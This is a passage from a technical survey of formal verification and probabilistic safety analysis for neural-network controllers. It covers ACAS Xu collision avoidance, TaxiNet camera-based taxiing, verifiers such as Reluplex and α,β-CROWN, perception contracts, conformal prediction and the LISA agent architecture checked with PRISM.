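The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable behaviour that the property wrongly ruled out. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn when the intruder is far away. The violation in the last row was a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table on that input, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

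The verification times reflect how much of the input space a property covers. The property about an approaching intruder covers a narrow range of distances and directions, and Reluplex took about 11 minutes to check it on each network. The property that timed out covers every distance, direction and speed. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic to run faster, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors could in principle invalidate a result.

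### From single advisories to whole encounters

Proving these properties does not show that the aircraft will avoid each other. In the head-on example, the network gives the required advisory, but too late to help. The aircraft are 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, which moves the aircraft little more than 20 feet sideways in that time. If both are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

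Whether an encounter ends well depends on a long series of advisories, each of which changes the situation for the next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this closed loop of networks and aircraft. They made favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, aircraft that follow each advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method has four steps:

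1. Round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. Checking the network then only requires running it on each grid point, however many units it has.
2. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small groups, about 1.27 million of them.
3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and keep only the positions where the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
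4. Repeat until no positions remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, the rounded system is unsafe.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and these also ended in near mid-air collisions. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft from behind. The slow aircraft is already clear of the intruder's path, and the two would miss each other without the system, but the system orders a right turn. The slow aircraft keeps turning right for almost a minute, back into the intruder's path, and the two come within 254 feet of each other.

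In another encounter, Bak and Tran think the fault was probably caused by a jump in the number that represents the intruder's direction. An intruder directly behind the aircraft can be given a direction of either −180 or +180 degrees. As the intruder crosses this line, the input jumps from one end of its range to the other, and the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision.

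Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe only after restricting the speeds. With the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the proof took 32 minutes. With fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder, it took about a minute. When the aircraft flew at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found that the original networks could lead to a near-collision. The successful proofs also check distances only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, close 2,400 feet between checks, enough to cross the whole 500-foot danger zone. Checking only once a second weakens the safety proofs but doesn't cast doubt on the collisions they found. Bak and Tran describe how to extend the method to continuous time.

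Random simulation would have missed many of these. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls such a search for violations falsification, as distinct from verification.

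### Verification tools in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly competition in which researchers compare their tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear bounds like the two lines in the tiny example, tightens them as much as possible, and splits cases only where the bounds are still too loose. It does this for many cases at once on a graphics processor.

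The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks, now with 186 tasks and a total time limit of six hours, or about two minutes per task. Others are much larger:

| Benchmark | Subject | Parameters | Input numbers | Average time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | stability of a neural controller | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds |
| Cersyve | certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 90 seconds |
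| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| TinyImageNet | image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16 | image classification | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes |

The table does not show that anyone can prove a network with 138 million parameters safe. A task that times out earns a tool no points but stays in the benchmark. The tasks that concern physical behaviour involve small networks with few inputs. In image tasks, tools typically check only whether the network's answer stays the same when the pixels of one given picture change slightly. For larger networks and inputs, one competing tool, NNV, offers a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

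The verifiers can also be wrong. An AI coding assistant wrote the second-place tool, Vibecheck, for its developers over two months. A tool loses 150 points for an incorrect answer and earns 10 for a correct one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, but if all the tools wrongly report that a property holds, the error goes unnoticed.

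Rounding still causes difficulty, as it did for Reluplex. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so "proved" and "violated" could both count as correct for the same task. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in borderline cases may still depend on the software that runs the network.

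### FEARL: verifying only the last step

The models that now let robots follow spoken instructions are far too large for any of these tools. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, therefore divide the robot's software in two, a design they call FEARL. A large controller condenses camera images and instructions into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module, with two layers of 32 units, combines this list with readings from dedicated safety sensors and chooses the action. Corsi and colleagues verify only the safety module.

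An indoor robot's safety sensors measure 11 distances by laser across the half-circle in front of it. One of the five rules is that the robot must not drive forward if the three middle distances are 0.2 metres or less. The safety module has to satisfy this rule whatever numbers the controller sends, even if they come from a completely wrong interpretation of the scene.

The verifier, ε-ProVe, divides the possible inputs into boxes and certifies those in which the module appears to obey all rules. Because it relies on sampling, the certificate is statistical. With 99.99 per cent confidence, at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume contains violations. Outside the certified region, a runtime monitor, which Corsi and colleagues call a shield, checks each action and replaces any that breaks a rule.

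| Simulated task | Certified share of inputs | Rule violations without / with shield | Success without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground (two-dimensional) | 99.4% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% / 0% | 73.1% / 71.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA (an existing robot model) | 91.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 80.1% / 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% / 0% | 89.6% / 87.2% |

Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. Corsi and colleagues also tested a version of the indoor system on a real robot. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 61 per cent of 18 runs and never collided. Without the shield, it collided in 28 per cent of runs. However, 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15 per cent.

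A share of the input volume can also be misleading, because a robot does not visit all inputs equally often. Undetected violations may fill up to 0.5 per cent of the certified volume. If the robot spends half its time in a thousandth of the volume, and that thousandth lies within the undetected violations, the certificate provides no useful guarantee. Corsi and colleagues' formula for the rate of violations accounts for these uneven visits, and in such a case its upper limit exceeds 100 per cent.

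With three possible actions and five rules, the shield could check every action, making it unnecessary to verify the network. Corsi and colleagues reply that checking becomes slow when actions are continuous and constraints are numerous, and that verification shows beforehand where the shield might change the robot's behaviour. The shield also works only if the rules allow at least one action. If obstacles are close on both the left and the right, the indoor rules together forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward, and the robot has no action for standing still.

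The guarantee assumes that the safety sensors are correctly calibrated and that their readings describe the surroundings. The processing of the laser data shows how much this assumption covers:

- If a laser beam does not return, the software enters the maximum distance of 3 metres. A glass door may therefore count as free space, which is the closed-world reading from the first section in numerical form.
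- Neighbouring beams are 18 degrees apart. At 0.2 metres the gap between them is about 6 centimetres, wide enough for a chair leg.
- The software averages the last three to five scans, about ten per second. If someone steps to within 0.15 metres of the robot, the average of five scans drops below 0.2 metres only with the fifth, 0.4 seconds after the first. At the simulated robot's top speed of 0.25 metres per second, it moves 10 centimetres in that time.

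An engineer can test each of these points and correct the thresholds, using a stopping-distance formula like the one in the previous section.

### No inequality for "person"

Corsi and colleagues note that their rules cover only what the safety sensors measure directly, and leave out requirements such as not placing a glass cup near the edge of a table. Better sensors would not remove this limit, because a laser measures the same distance whether the obstacle is a person or a cupboard. A rule that treats people differently from other obstacles needs a component that recognises them, usually a network that processes camera images.

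For a network that detects people in images, nobody can write the property to be proved. In ACAS Xu, "the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" is a condition on one input, whereas "this image contains a person" is a condition on thousands of pixel values, and no known formula separates the images that satisfy it from those that do not. A program that did so reliably would itself be the person detector that the engineer wants to verify. A faster verifier would still have no definition to check the network against.

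Researchers therefore often prove local robustness, which needs no such definition. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a margin δ, if it gives the same answer for every input that differs from x by at most δ in each number. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for this at five inputs. At one of them, the advisory stayed the same for δ = 0.025 but not for δ = 0.05. That change may be correct, because the right advisory has to change somewhere, and near that boundary a small difference in the input should change it.

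For a person detector, local robustness is much weaker than correctness. A network that answers "no person" to every image is perfectly robust. If a network overlooks a person in the original picture, robustness means it also overlooks them in every slightly altered version. These versions include few of the pictures a camera would take next. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and δ is 2. When a person in a dark coat moves sideways by one pixel in front of a white wall, the pixels along the edge of the coat change by 100 or more, so the proof does not cover the new picture. Robustness is still useful against faint noise or deliberate tampering with pixels.

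In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator network produces road images with a vehicle at a chosen distance and passes them to the network that judges them. The combined network has only five inputs, including the distance, so an engineer can again write inequalities. But a proof then covers only images that the generator can produce, and the generator is also a learned component.

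## TaxiNet: safety analysis when a camera network supplies the state

TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. It returns the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees. A controller turns these estimates into steering commands. Boeing is developing the experimental system to keep aircraft in the middle of the taxiway.

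The TaxiNet system is not a knowledge-based robot, since it stores no facts and does not reason about its surroundings. It is useful here because several research teams have analysed the same perception problem by different methods, so their guarantees can be compared. They all face the difficulty described at the end of the previous section, which is that nobody can write a formula for the images that show an aircraft two metres left of the line. They have equations for the controller and the aircraft's movement, so each team looks for a simpler substitute for the camera and the network.

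### From a wrong estimate to a wrong position

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, study a small network of this kind, which guides a Cessna down a runway at 5 metres per second. (Sydney Katz led this work. The Katz of Reluplex is Guy Katz.) The controller uses a simple rule:

steering angle = −0.74 × distance − 0.44 × heading error

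If the aircraft is 2 metres from the centreline and parallel to it, the rule steers it about 1.5 degrees back towards the line. If the network's heading estimate is always 5 degrees too far to the right, the controller corrects for a turn that has not happened, and the aircraft drifts left until the distance term cancels the error, about 3 metres from the centreline (0.44 × 5 / 0.74). The edge of the runway is 10 metres from the centreline, so the aircraft stays on the runway, but a steady error of 17 degrees would take it off.

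### A generator in place of the camera

As *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains, one current approach replaces the camera with a second network that produces images. Katz, Corso and colleagues took this approach in five steps:

1. They collected 10,000 images in a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway and each with a known position and heading. They reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels.
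2. They trained a generator, a network that learns to produce images which another network cannot distinguish from the collected ones. Its inputs are the position, the heading and two extra numbers for everything else that varies, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view.
3. They trained a simpler network to imitate the generator, because verification tools could not handle the original type, and joined it to the steering network. The combined network has 4 inputs instead of 128 pixels.
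4. They divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause.
5. From these angles they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The result is a proof that the aircraft stays on the runway for its whole journey from any starting position between the edges, provided that its initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it comes close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays close to it. The analysis is inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outwards, and such an aircraft probably has no room to turn.

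As in the road-image benchmark of the previous section, the proof covers only generated images. Strictly speaking, it does not even cover the training images, because the generator is unlikely to reproduce them exactly. Katz, Corso and colleagues measured how far each training image is from the nearest generated one. In the furthest training image, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle than in its nearest generated image. But a small distance does not guarantee similar steering, because small changes in pixels can alter a network's output considerably. The researchers leave combining generated images with pixel noise to future work.

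The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs after finding in early results that the generator often produced faulty images at the extremes. This is reasonable if the camera never delivers such images, but it means they partly decide which images count as possible.

A geometric mapping from states to images can sometimes replace the learned generator. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, construct a mapping whose output they can bound, and prove that their calculation includes every state the modelled system can reach. An engineer can inspect such a mapping more easily than a network's weights. Katz, Corso and colleagues object that an exact geometric mapping often does not exist for complicated real scenes.

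### Measured error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, do not model images at all. They ran Boeing's network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its errors. They first divided the distances into five classes and the headings into three. For headings, the counts give these rates:

| True heading | Estimate "straight" | Estimate "left" | Estimate "right" |
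|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A table of this kind is a confusion matrix. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat each row as the probabilities for a random draw. At every step, their model draws an estimate of the current position and heading, the controller picks a command, and the aircraft moves to a new class. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. For 30 steps this takes less than a tenth of a second, and a larger network would not make it slower.

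The aircraft can fail in two steps. Suppose it is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. At the published rates, the estimate has a 27 per cent chance of making the controller turn right, mostly because the network misclassifies a straight heading as a left one. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right. The next estimate has a 3.7 per cent chance of causing another right turn, which would exceed the 35-degree limit. The probability of this sequence is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent.

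This calculation assumes that errors at successive steps are independent, but the camera sees almost the same scene at the next step. If glare makes a straight heading look like a left one, the same glare may well spoil the next image, and the probability of a second mistake is then much higher than 3.7 per cent. The model also treats errors in distance and heading as independent of each other, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification.

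Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime monitor that checks the activity inside the network for patterns that have accompanied large errors. If it finds one, the system takes another picture, and after too many failed checks in a row it aborts. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 per cent passed, and on these the network classified 76 per cent of headings correctly, compared with 70 per cent without the monitor. The monitor also lowered the calculated probability of failure.

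The researchers also found that the system would very rarely abort. Their printed model allows ten attempts, and the probability that all ten pictures fail is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. This again assumes that the failures are independent, but ten pictures of the same glare might all fail.

The rates are estimated from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second tool to calculate confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but it could handle only four steps within two hours. It also left out errors that never occurred in the data. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14 per cent.

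### Perception contracts

Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues helped to develop a method that starts from the controller. It asks how wrong an estimate may be before the controller can no longer keep the system safe. A perception contract M assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It has to meet two conditions for a set R of safe states:

- Correctness: if the system is in R and the controller receives any estimate from M(x), the next state is also in R.
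- Conformance: in every state in R and under every listed environmental condition, the network's estimate is in M(x).

Correctness makes R an invariant, like the ground robot's distance condition, so the system stays in R as long as conformance holds. This is assume-guarantee reasoning with the network as one component.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes how to construct a contract. The centre of each set M(x) follows the network's average estimate, calculated using data from the network. An analysis of the control program then determines the set's size and shape to keep the system out of unsafe states. The sets are therefore as large as safety allows, whether or not the network is accurate enough to stay within them. Finally, the engineer replaces the network with the contract in the program code and checks the result with a program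 analysis tool.

Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller, the vehicle and M, but they can only test conformance on data because it concerns the camera and the network. Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues applied the method to a camera-based lane-keeping system. For the runway controller above, a contract might allow heading errors of up to 5 degrees. The proof would have to cover both steady errors and errors that change from moment to moment.

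### Correcting estimates while driving

A moving vehicle cannot check a contract directly, because M(x) depends on the true state, which is not available to the vehicle. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses the contract in reverse. The method takes all the states that could have produced an estimate y and selects the riskiest, and the controller acts as if that were the true state. For example, if the camera network estimates that a car is 20 metres ahead and the true distance could be anything from 12 to 24 metres, the controller brakes for a car at 12 metres.

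They tested this in a driving simulator, with cars that had to stay in their lane and keep their distance from a car in front. Another network learned the sets of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios:

| Source of the state | Safe scenarios |
|---|---|
| Simulator's true values | 54 of 54 |
| Camera networks | 9 of 54 |
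| Camera networks with correction | 42 of 54 |

Without correction, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. Correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the corrected journeys took only 2.8 per cent longer on average than journeys with perfect perception. In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the method's set of possible states. The choice of controller evidently matters too, since nine of these 12 scenarios involved the same controller, while another had no failures on the same tracks in the same weather.

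Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system is always safe if the true state is always in the set. On test data, the true state was in the set 91.2 per cent of the time. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten correct sets in a row would be 40 per cent. Most of the corrected scenarios were still safe, which shows that a brief miss often does no harm, but the theorem does not establish when a miss is harmless.

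The proof also assumes that a command that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. This is plausible for braking behind another car but doubtful for steering. If the car could be either 60 centimetres right of the lane's centre or 50 centimetres left of it, the method treats the first as riskier and steers left, which is the wrong direction if the car is actually left of centre.

### Conformal prediction

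In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) consider it an open question whether generated images are a valid substitute for real ones. They instead bound the network's error with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to calculate a bound that has a chosen probability of holding for a new error.

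Suppose an engineer taxis an aircraft nine times, measures its true position independently, and records the network's largest position error in each run, in metres:

0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1, 1.9

The engineer wants a bound that holds for the whole of the next run with a probability of 80 per cent, so the permitted failure rate α is 0.2. With N recorded errors, the bound is the k-th smallest of them, where

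k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the bound is the eighth error, 1.1 metres.

This follows from ranking the ten errors from smallest to largest after the tenth run. If that run was like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It exceeds 1.1 metres only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10. The argument holds without any knowledge of the network or any assumption that the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve.

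A higher probability requires a larger bound or more data. For 90 per cent, k is 9 and the bound is 1.9 metres. For 95 per cent, k is 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method gives no finite bound. The engineer would need at least 19 runs to get one. The method also does not limit the size of the error in the remaining cases. In the example, the error in the one run in five that exceeds 1.1 metres could be 1.2 metres or 12 metres.

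The ranking argument requires the past runs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement. The example uses one number per run because the errors in successive images from a run depend on each other, so the images are not exchangeable. An engineer could also calculate a separate bound for each time step and divide the permitted failure rate among the steps. But for a run of 90 steps and a total failure rate of 5 per cent, this would require at least 1,799 runs and give very cautious bounds.

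### Bounds that depend on the state

A single bound for a whole run must cover the largest errors anywhere on the route. Geng and colleagues observe that errors often depend on where the system is or how it moves, since camera images may blur at high speed, for example. They divide the possible states into regions, find each run's largest error in each region, and calculate a separate bound for each region. The permitted failure rates of the regions add up to the total, here 5 per cent. An optimisation program chooses the region boundaries using different runs from those that set the bounds, so the choice does not bias the result.

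A verification tool then calculates all the states the system could reach if the error can take any value up to the local bound. A run stays within these states with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Geng and colleagues applied this to two systems, neither of which was TaxiNet. One was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image. They simulated 4,000 runs, using half for calibration and half for testing.

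| Mountain Car | Total width of the calculated positions | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds for two regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Bounds for seven regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Best bounds that vary with time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

A smaller width is better because it rules out more positions. Seven regions gave a clearly tighter result than bounds that vary with time, but the calculation took five times as long. With two regions, the result was much worse than with the older method.

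The other system was a model racing car that estimates its position from laser distance measurements, with the largest errors near a corner. The best results guaranteed a distance of about 21 centimetres from the walls, a small advantage over the 20 centimetres guaranteed with bounds that vary with time.

The network was trained on sharp images, but the Mountain Car experiment used blurred ones. Geng and colleagues describe this as a test under changed conditions, but the images were blurred in both the calibration runs and the test runs. The experiment therefore shows that the bounds can hold for a network working outside its training conditions. It does not test what happens if conditions change after calibration.

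### What each conclusion leaves open

| Method | Conclusion | What nobody has proved |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | The aircraft stays on the runway for all images of the generator. | Real images are among them. |
| Measured error rates | The aircraft fails with a certain probability within a certain number of steps. | The dataset represents real operation, and errors are independent. |
| Perception contract | The system is safe if every estimate is in the acceptable set. | The network's estimates are in that set. |
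| Conformal prediction | A run stays within the calculated states with a chosen probability. | New runs resemble the calibration runs. |

The generator's guarantee is the hardest to apply to a real aircraft, although it sounds the strongest because it contains no probability. The measured distance between real and generated images does not translate into a risk of leaving the runway. A contract guarantees less but is easier to use, since an engineer can test its premise without repeating the proof. It also combines well with conformal prediction. If the controller tolerates heading errors of up to 5 degrees, and calibration gives a 95 per cent bound of 4 degrees for whole runs, then a run is safe with a probability of at least 95 per cent, provided that conditions stay the same as during calibration.

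### When it gets dark

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and calculated TaxiNet's error rates for each group. The network classified 91.25 per cent of headings correctly in the bright images but only 53.87 per cent in the dark ones. Among the dark images taken when the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight ahead, the network more often reported that the aircraft was on the line but turned to one side (621 images) than that it was straight (499).

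They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline during two periods of 20 steps each. The figures are worst cases over all starting conditions in which the aircraft has at least a 90 per cent probability of being on the line and pointing straight along it.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
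| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Random mixture, as in the undivided dataset | 30.7% |

The mixture gives a figure that is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes unchanging conditions, and the table shows how the result changes if that assumption is false.

The safety proof by Katz, Corso and colleagues covers only the images their generator can produce. They trained the generator on images from one stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. They adjusted every image to the same average brightness, which compensates for even dimming but not for a long shadow across the centreline. If the generator never produces such shadows, the proof does not cover an aircraft that encounters one.

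With a perception contract, the proof about the controller assumes that the network's estimates stay within an acceptable set. In the dark, they may leave that set. The proof remains valid, but its premise can fail, so the engineer knows to test the premise again.

Conformal prediction no longer guarantees its stated probability when conditions differ from those during calibration. Suppose that darkness doubles every error in the list of nine. The bound of 1.1 metres, which was supposed to hold in 80 per cent of runs, now covers only four of the nine errors. The calculated bound stays the same because the formula uses only the old errors. Even a better controller can invalidate the guarantee if it takes the aircraft to parts of the taxiway that the aircraft rarely visited during calibration, because the old errors may no longer be representative.

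Watson and colleagues offer a partial remedy for conditions known in advance. If the probability of failure in each period is at most ε under every listed lighting condition, and each period ends in a situation at least as good as the one it was required to start from, then the probability of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever the order of bright and dark periods. With ε at 3 per cent, the limit over ten periods is 26 per cent. Extending the result to fog would require separate images and error rates.

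Someone has to compare the guarantee with what happens in operation, to account for conditions that nobody listed. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats this comparison as a separate problem from modelling perception and proving safety. A monitor like the one for TaxiNet could also help. About 18 per cent of the images in Boeing's dataset failed that monitor's check, so if half the camera's images fail it one evening, the error rates from the dataset probably no longer apply.

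### When the output is a symbol

In a knowledge-based robot, the camera network usually supplies a symbol such as "person ahead" instead of a distance, so errors have a different effect. In the runway controller, a position error of 10 centimetres changes the steering by less than a tenth of a degree. A rule, however, either fires or does not, so a tiny error near a threshold can change the robot's action completely, while a large error far from it may change nothing. The controller in the model by Păsăreanu and colleagues already uses nine such rules. Under two of them, a centred aircraft goes straight if it is heading straight and turns right if it is heading left. If the network mistakes "straight" for "left", the aircraft turns right and leaves the line.

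If a symbol depends on a measured distance, an error bound still helps. The delivery robot from the first section stops when an obstacle is within 0.8 metres. If a camera network measures the distance and conformal prediction gives an error bound of 0.3 metres, the engineer can raise the threshold to 1.1 metres. As long as the bound holds, the robot will then stop for every obstacle within 0.8 metres, though it may also stop for some that are farther away.

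There is no such margin between "person" and "cupboard". The methods still apply, but in a different form:

- A confusion matrix gives the rate at which the network overlooks people, and a probabilistic model checker can calculate how often the wrong rule fires as a result. The section on LISA describes an agent whose beliefs have probabilities of this kind.
- A contract becomes a condition such as "whenever a person is within 2 metres, the knowledge base contains `person_ahead`". Model checking can prove that the robot then stops. Only testing can support the condition itself.
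- Conformal prediction returns a set of answers, such as {person, cupboard}, that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

A robot can follow a rule about people by standing still whenever the set contains "person". Standing still does not work if the robot has to know which answer is right, for example when it must hand medicine to one of two residents and the set contains both. It then has to ask someone, as the robots in a later section do.

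## LISA: checking an agent whose beliefs may be wrong

An error rate for a camera network is useful to a knowledge-based robot only if someone connects it to the robot's rules and plans. Izzo, Qu and Veres designed the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA), an agent architecture that makes this connection easier (*Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, 2016). A LISA agent has beliefs and plans, like the BDI agents described earlier. A translation program turns it into a model for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker that also analysed TaxiNet.

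An engineer can then ask, for example, "What is the probability that the robot ever enters the area?" In PRISM's notation this is

P=? [ F in_area = 1 ]

where F means "eventually", like ◇ in the earlier sections, and F≤100 would mean "within 100 steps".

### From an agent program to a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between states. For a LISA agent, a state consists of the agent's current beliefs, the latest changes to them, and its position in each plan. The agent's own rules determine some of the changes. The others come from percepts, which are symbols the sensors supply, and from action feedbacks, which report how an action ended.

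The programmer has to supply probabilities for both. In *Verification-driven design and programming of autonomous robots* (Izzo, 2017), the programmer gives each percept a peak probability, an average number of reasoning cycles and a spread. With the values 0.6, 5 and 2, the belief switches on with a probability of 0.2 in the third cycle, 0.4 in the fourth, 0.6 in the fifth, 0.4 in the sixth and 0.2 in the seventh. Three more numbers describe when it switches off.

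The translator creates a true-or-false variable for each belief and a counter for each plan. Every reasoning cycle takes two steps in the model, one to update the beliefs and one to advance the plans.

LISA is a simplified version of Jason, a widely used BDI language. A Jason agent handles one event and carries out one action per cycle. Functions outside the agent program select them, so a model has to allow for every selection these functions might make. LISA handles all events at once and advances all its plans in parallel, so the only open choice is between plans with the same trigger. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* proves that, if the probabilities of all percepts and action feedbacks are known, the agent is a Markov chain when no two plans share a trigger and a Markov decision process otherwise. In the second case, the choice between plans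 stays open, and PRISM calculates the lowest and highest probability over all ways of choosing.

### The mine-hunting boat

The main case study is a simulated boat that searches an area of sea for mines, track by track. The agent has ten plans and four percepts: the sea is too rough, the boat is at a waypoint, the boat has reached its last waypoint, and it has missed some spots. In rough seas the boat parks and waits for instructions. If it has missed spots, it can follow a plan to go back at once or a plan to go back later. Izzo wrote one version in which these two plans share a trigger and another in which no plans share a trigger.

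| | Markov chain | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 157,072 | 270,268 |
| Mission complete within 100 steps | 63.9% | at least 63.6% |
| Instructions "continue" and "abort" ever active together | 0% | 0% |
| Mission ever complete before any error | 44.2% | at most 44.7% |
| Error within 100 steps | 67.1% | at most 67.2% |

PRISM took about 38 seconds to build each model on a laptop and about 2 seconds to answer the first question.

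An "error" here means that the agent holds contradictory beliefs, for example that it has reached the last waypoint but is not at a waypoint. Izzo concludes from the high error probability that the agent's logic probably contains a fault, but the printed PRISM code suggests that the fault is in the description of the sensors. There, "at a waypoint" switches off after four cycles but "last waypoint reached" never does, so the two beliefs contradict each other a few cycles after the boat reaches its last waypoint, whatever the agent does. A hand calculation from the printed probabilities gives a 67.1 per cent chance of this contradiction within 100 steps, which accounts for almost all of the error probability.

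The translation also changed some numbers. The agent program gives a peak probability of 0.1 for arriving at a waypoint, but the printed model uses 0.9. With 0.1, the same calculation by hand gives an error probability of about 12 per cent. For rough seas, 0.1 in the program became 0.01 in the model.

Izzo chose the probabilities of the action feedbacks arbitrarily, as a proof of concept, so the table is not a forecast for a real boat. It shows that PRISM can handle an agent of this size. In a real project, a mistake like the one for waypoints would change a safety figure by a factor of more than five.

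### A probability about beliefs

The boat model has a variable for the belief "at a waypoint" but none for the boat's actual position. The belief switches on and off even while the boat is parked. If in_area is a belief of this kind, the answer to the question at the start of this section is a belief-level guarantee, giving the probability that the robot ever *believes* it is in the area.

To get a result about the world itself, the engineer has to add a variable for the true state and make the percept depend on it. For example, when a person is present, the detector might report them in 95 per cent of frames. The TaxiNet analysis did this with measured confusion rates. A second theorem by Izzo and colleagues allows the same for LISA, provided that the surroundings and the human operators can be modelled as Markov chains.

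LISA can also use PRISM during a mission. The agent loads its current beliefs as the starting state and picks the plan with the best chance of success. The calculation treats these beliefs as certain, even when they are false. If the robot wrongly believes that the area is empty, every forecast starts from an empty area. Izzo acknowledges that this use of the model still needs extensive testing.

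### What a threshold removes

Beliefs in LISA are either true or false, but a detector usually returns a score. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that a person is present in 45 per cent of the frames with a score of 0.45. If software stores "person" for scores of 0.5 or more, then 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same belief, and so do 0.49 and 0.01. A score that wavers around 0.5 makes the belief switch on and off. (Unstable classifications also played a part in the crash that the next section describes.)

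The threshold also prevents the robot from combining weak evidence. Suppose a person is in the area 10 per cent of the time, and a camera reading and a heat sensor reading, each taken alone, raise that probability to 45 per cent. Each reading then raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:11, a factor of about 7.4. If the sensors' errors are independent, both readings together raise the odds to about 6:1, or 86 per cent. With the threshold, each sensor reports "no person", and the robot cannot recover the 86 per cent from those two reports.

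A single threshold also applies to every rule, even though a robot should brake for a possible person at a much lower score than it needs to greet one.

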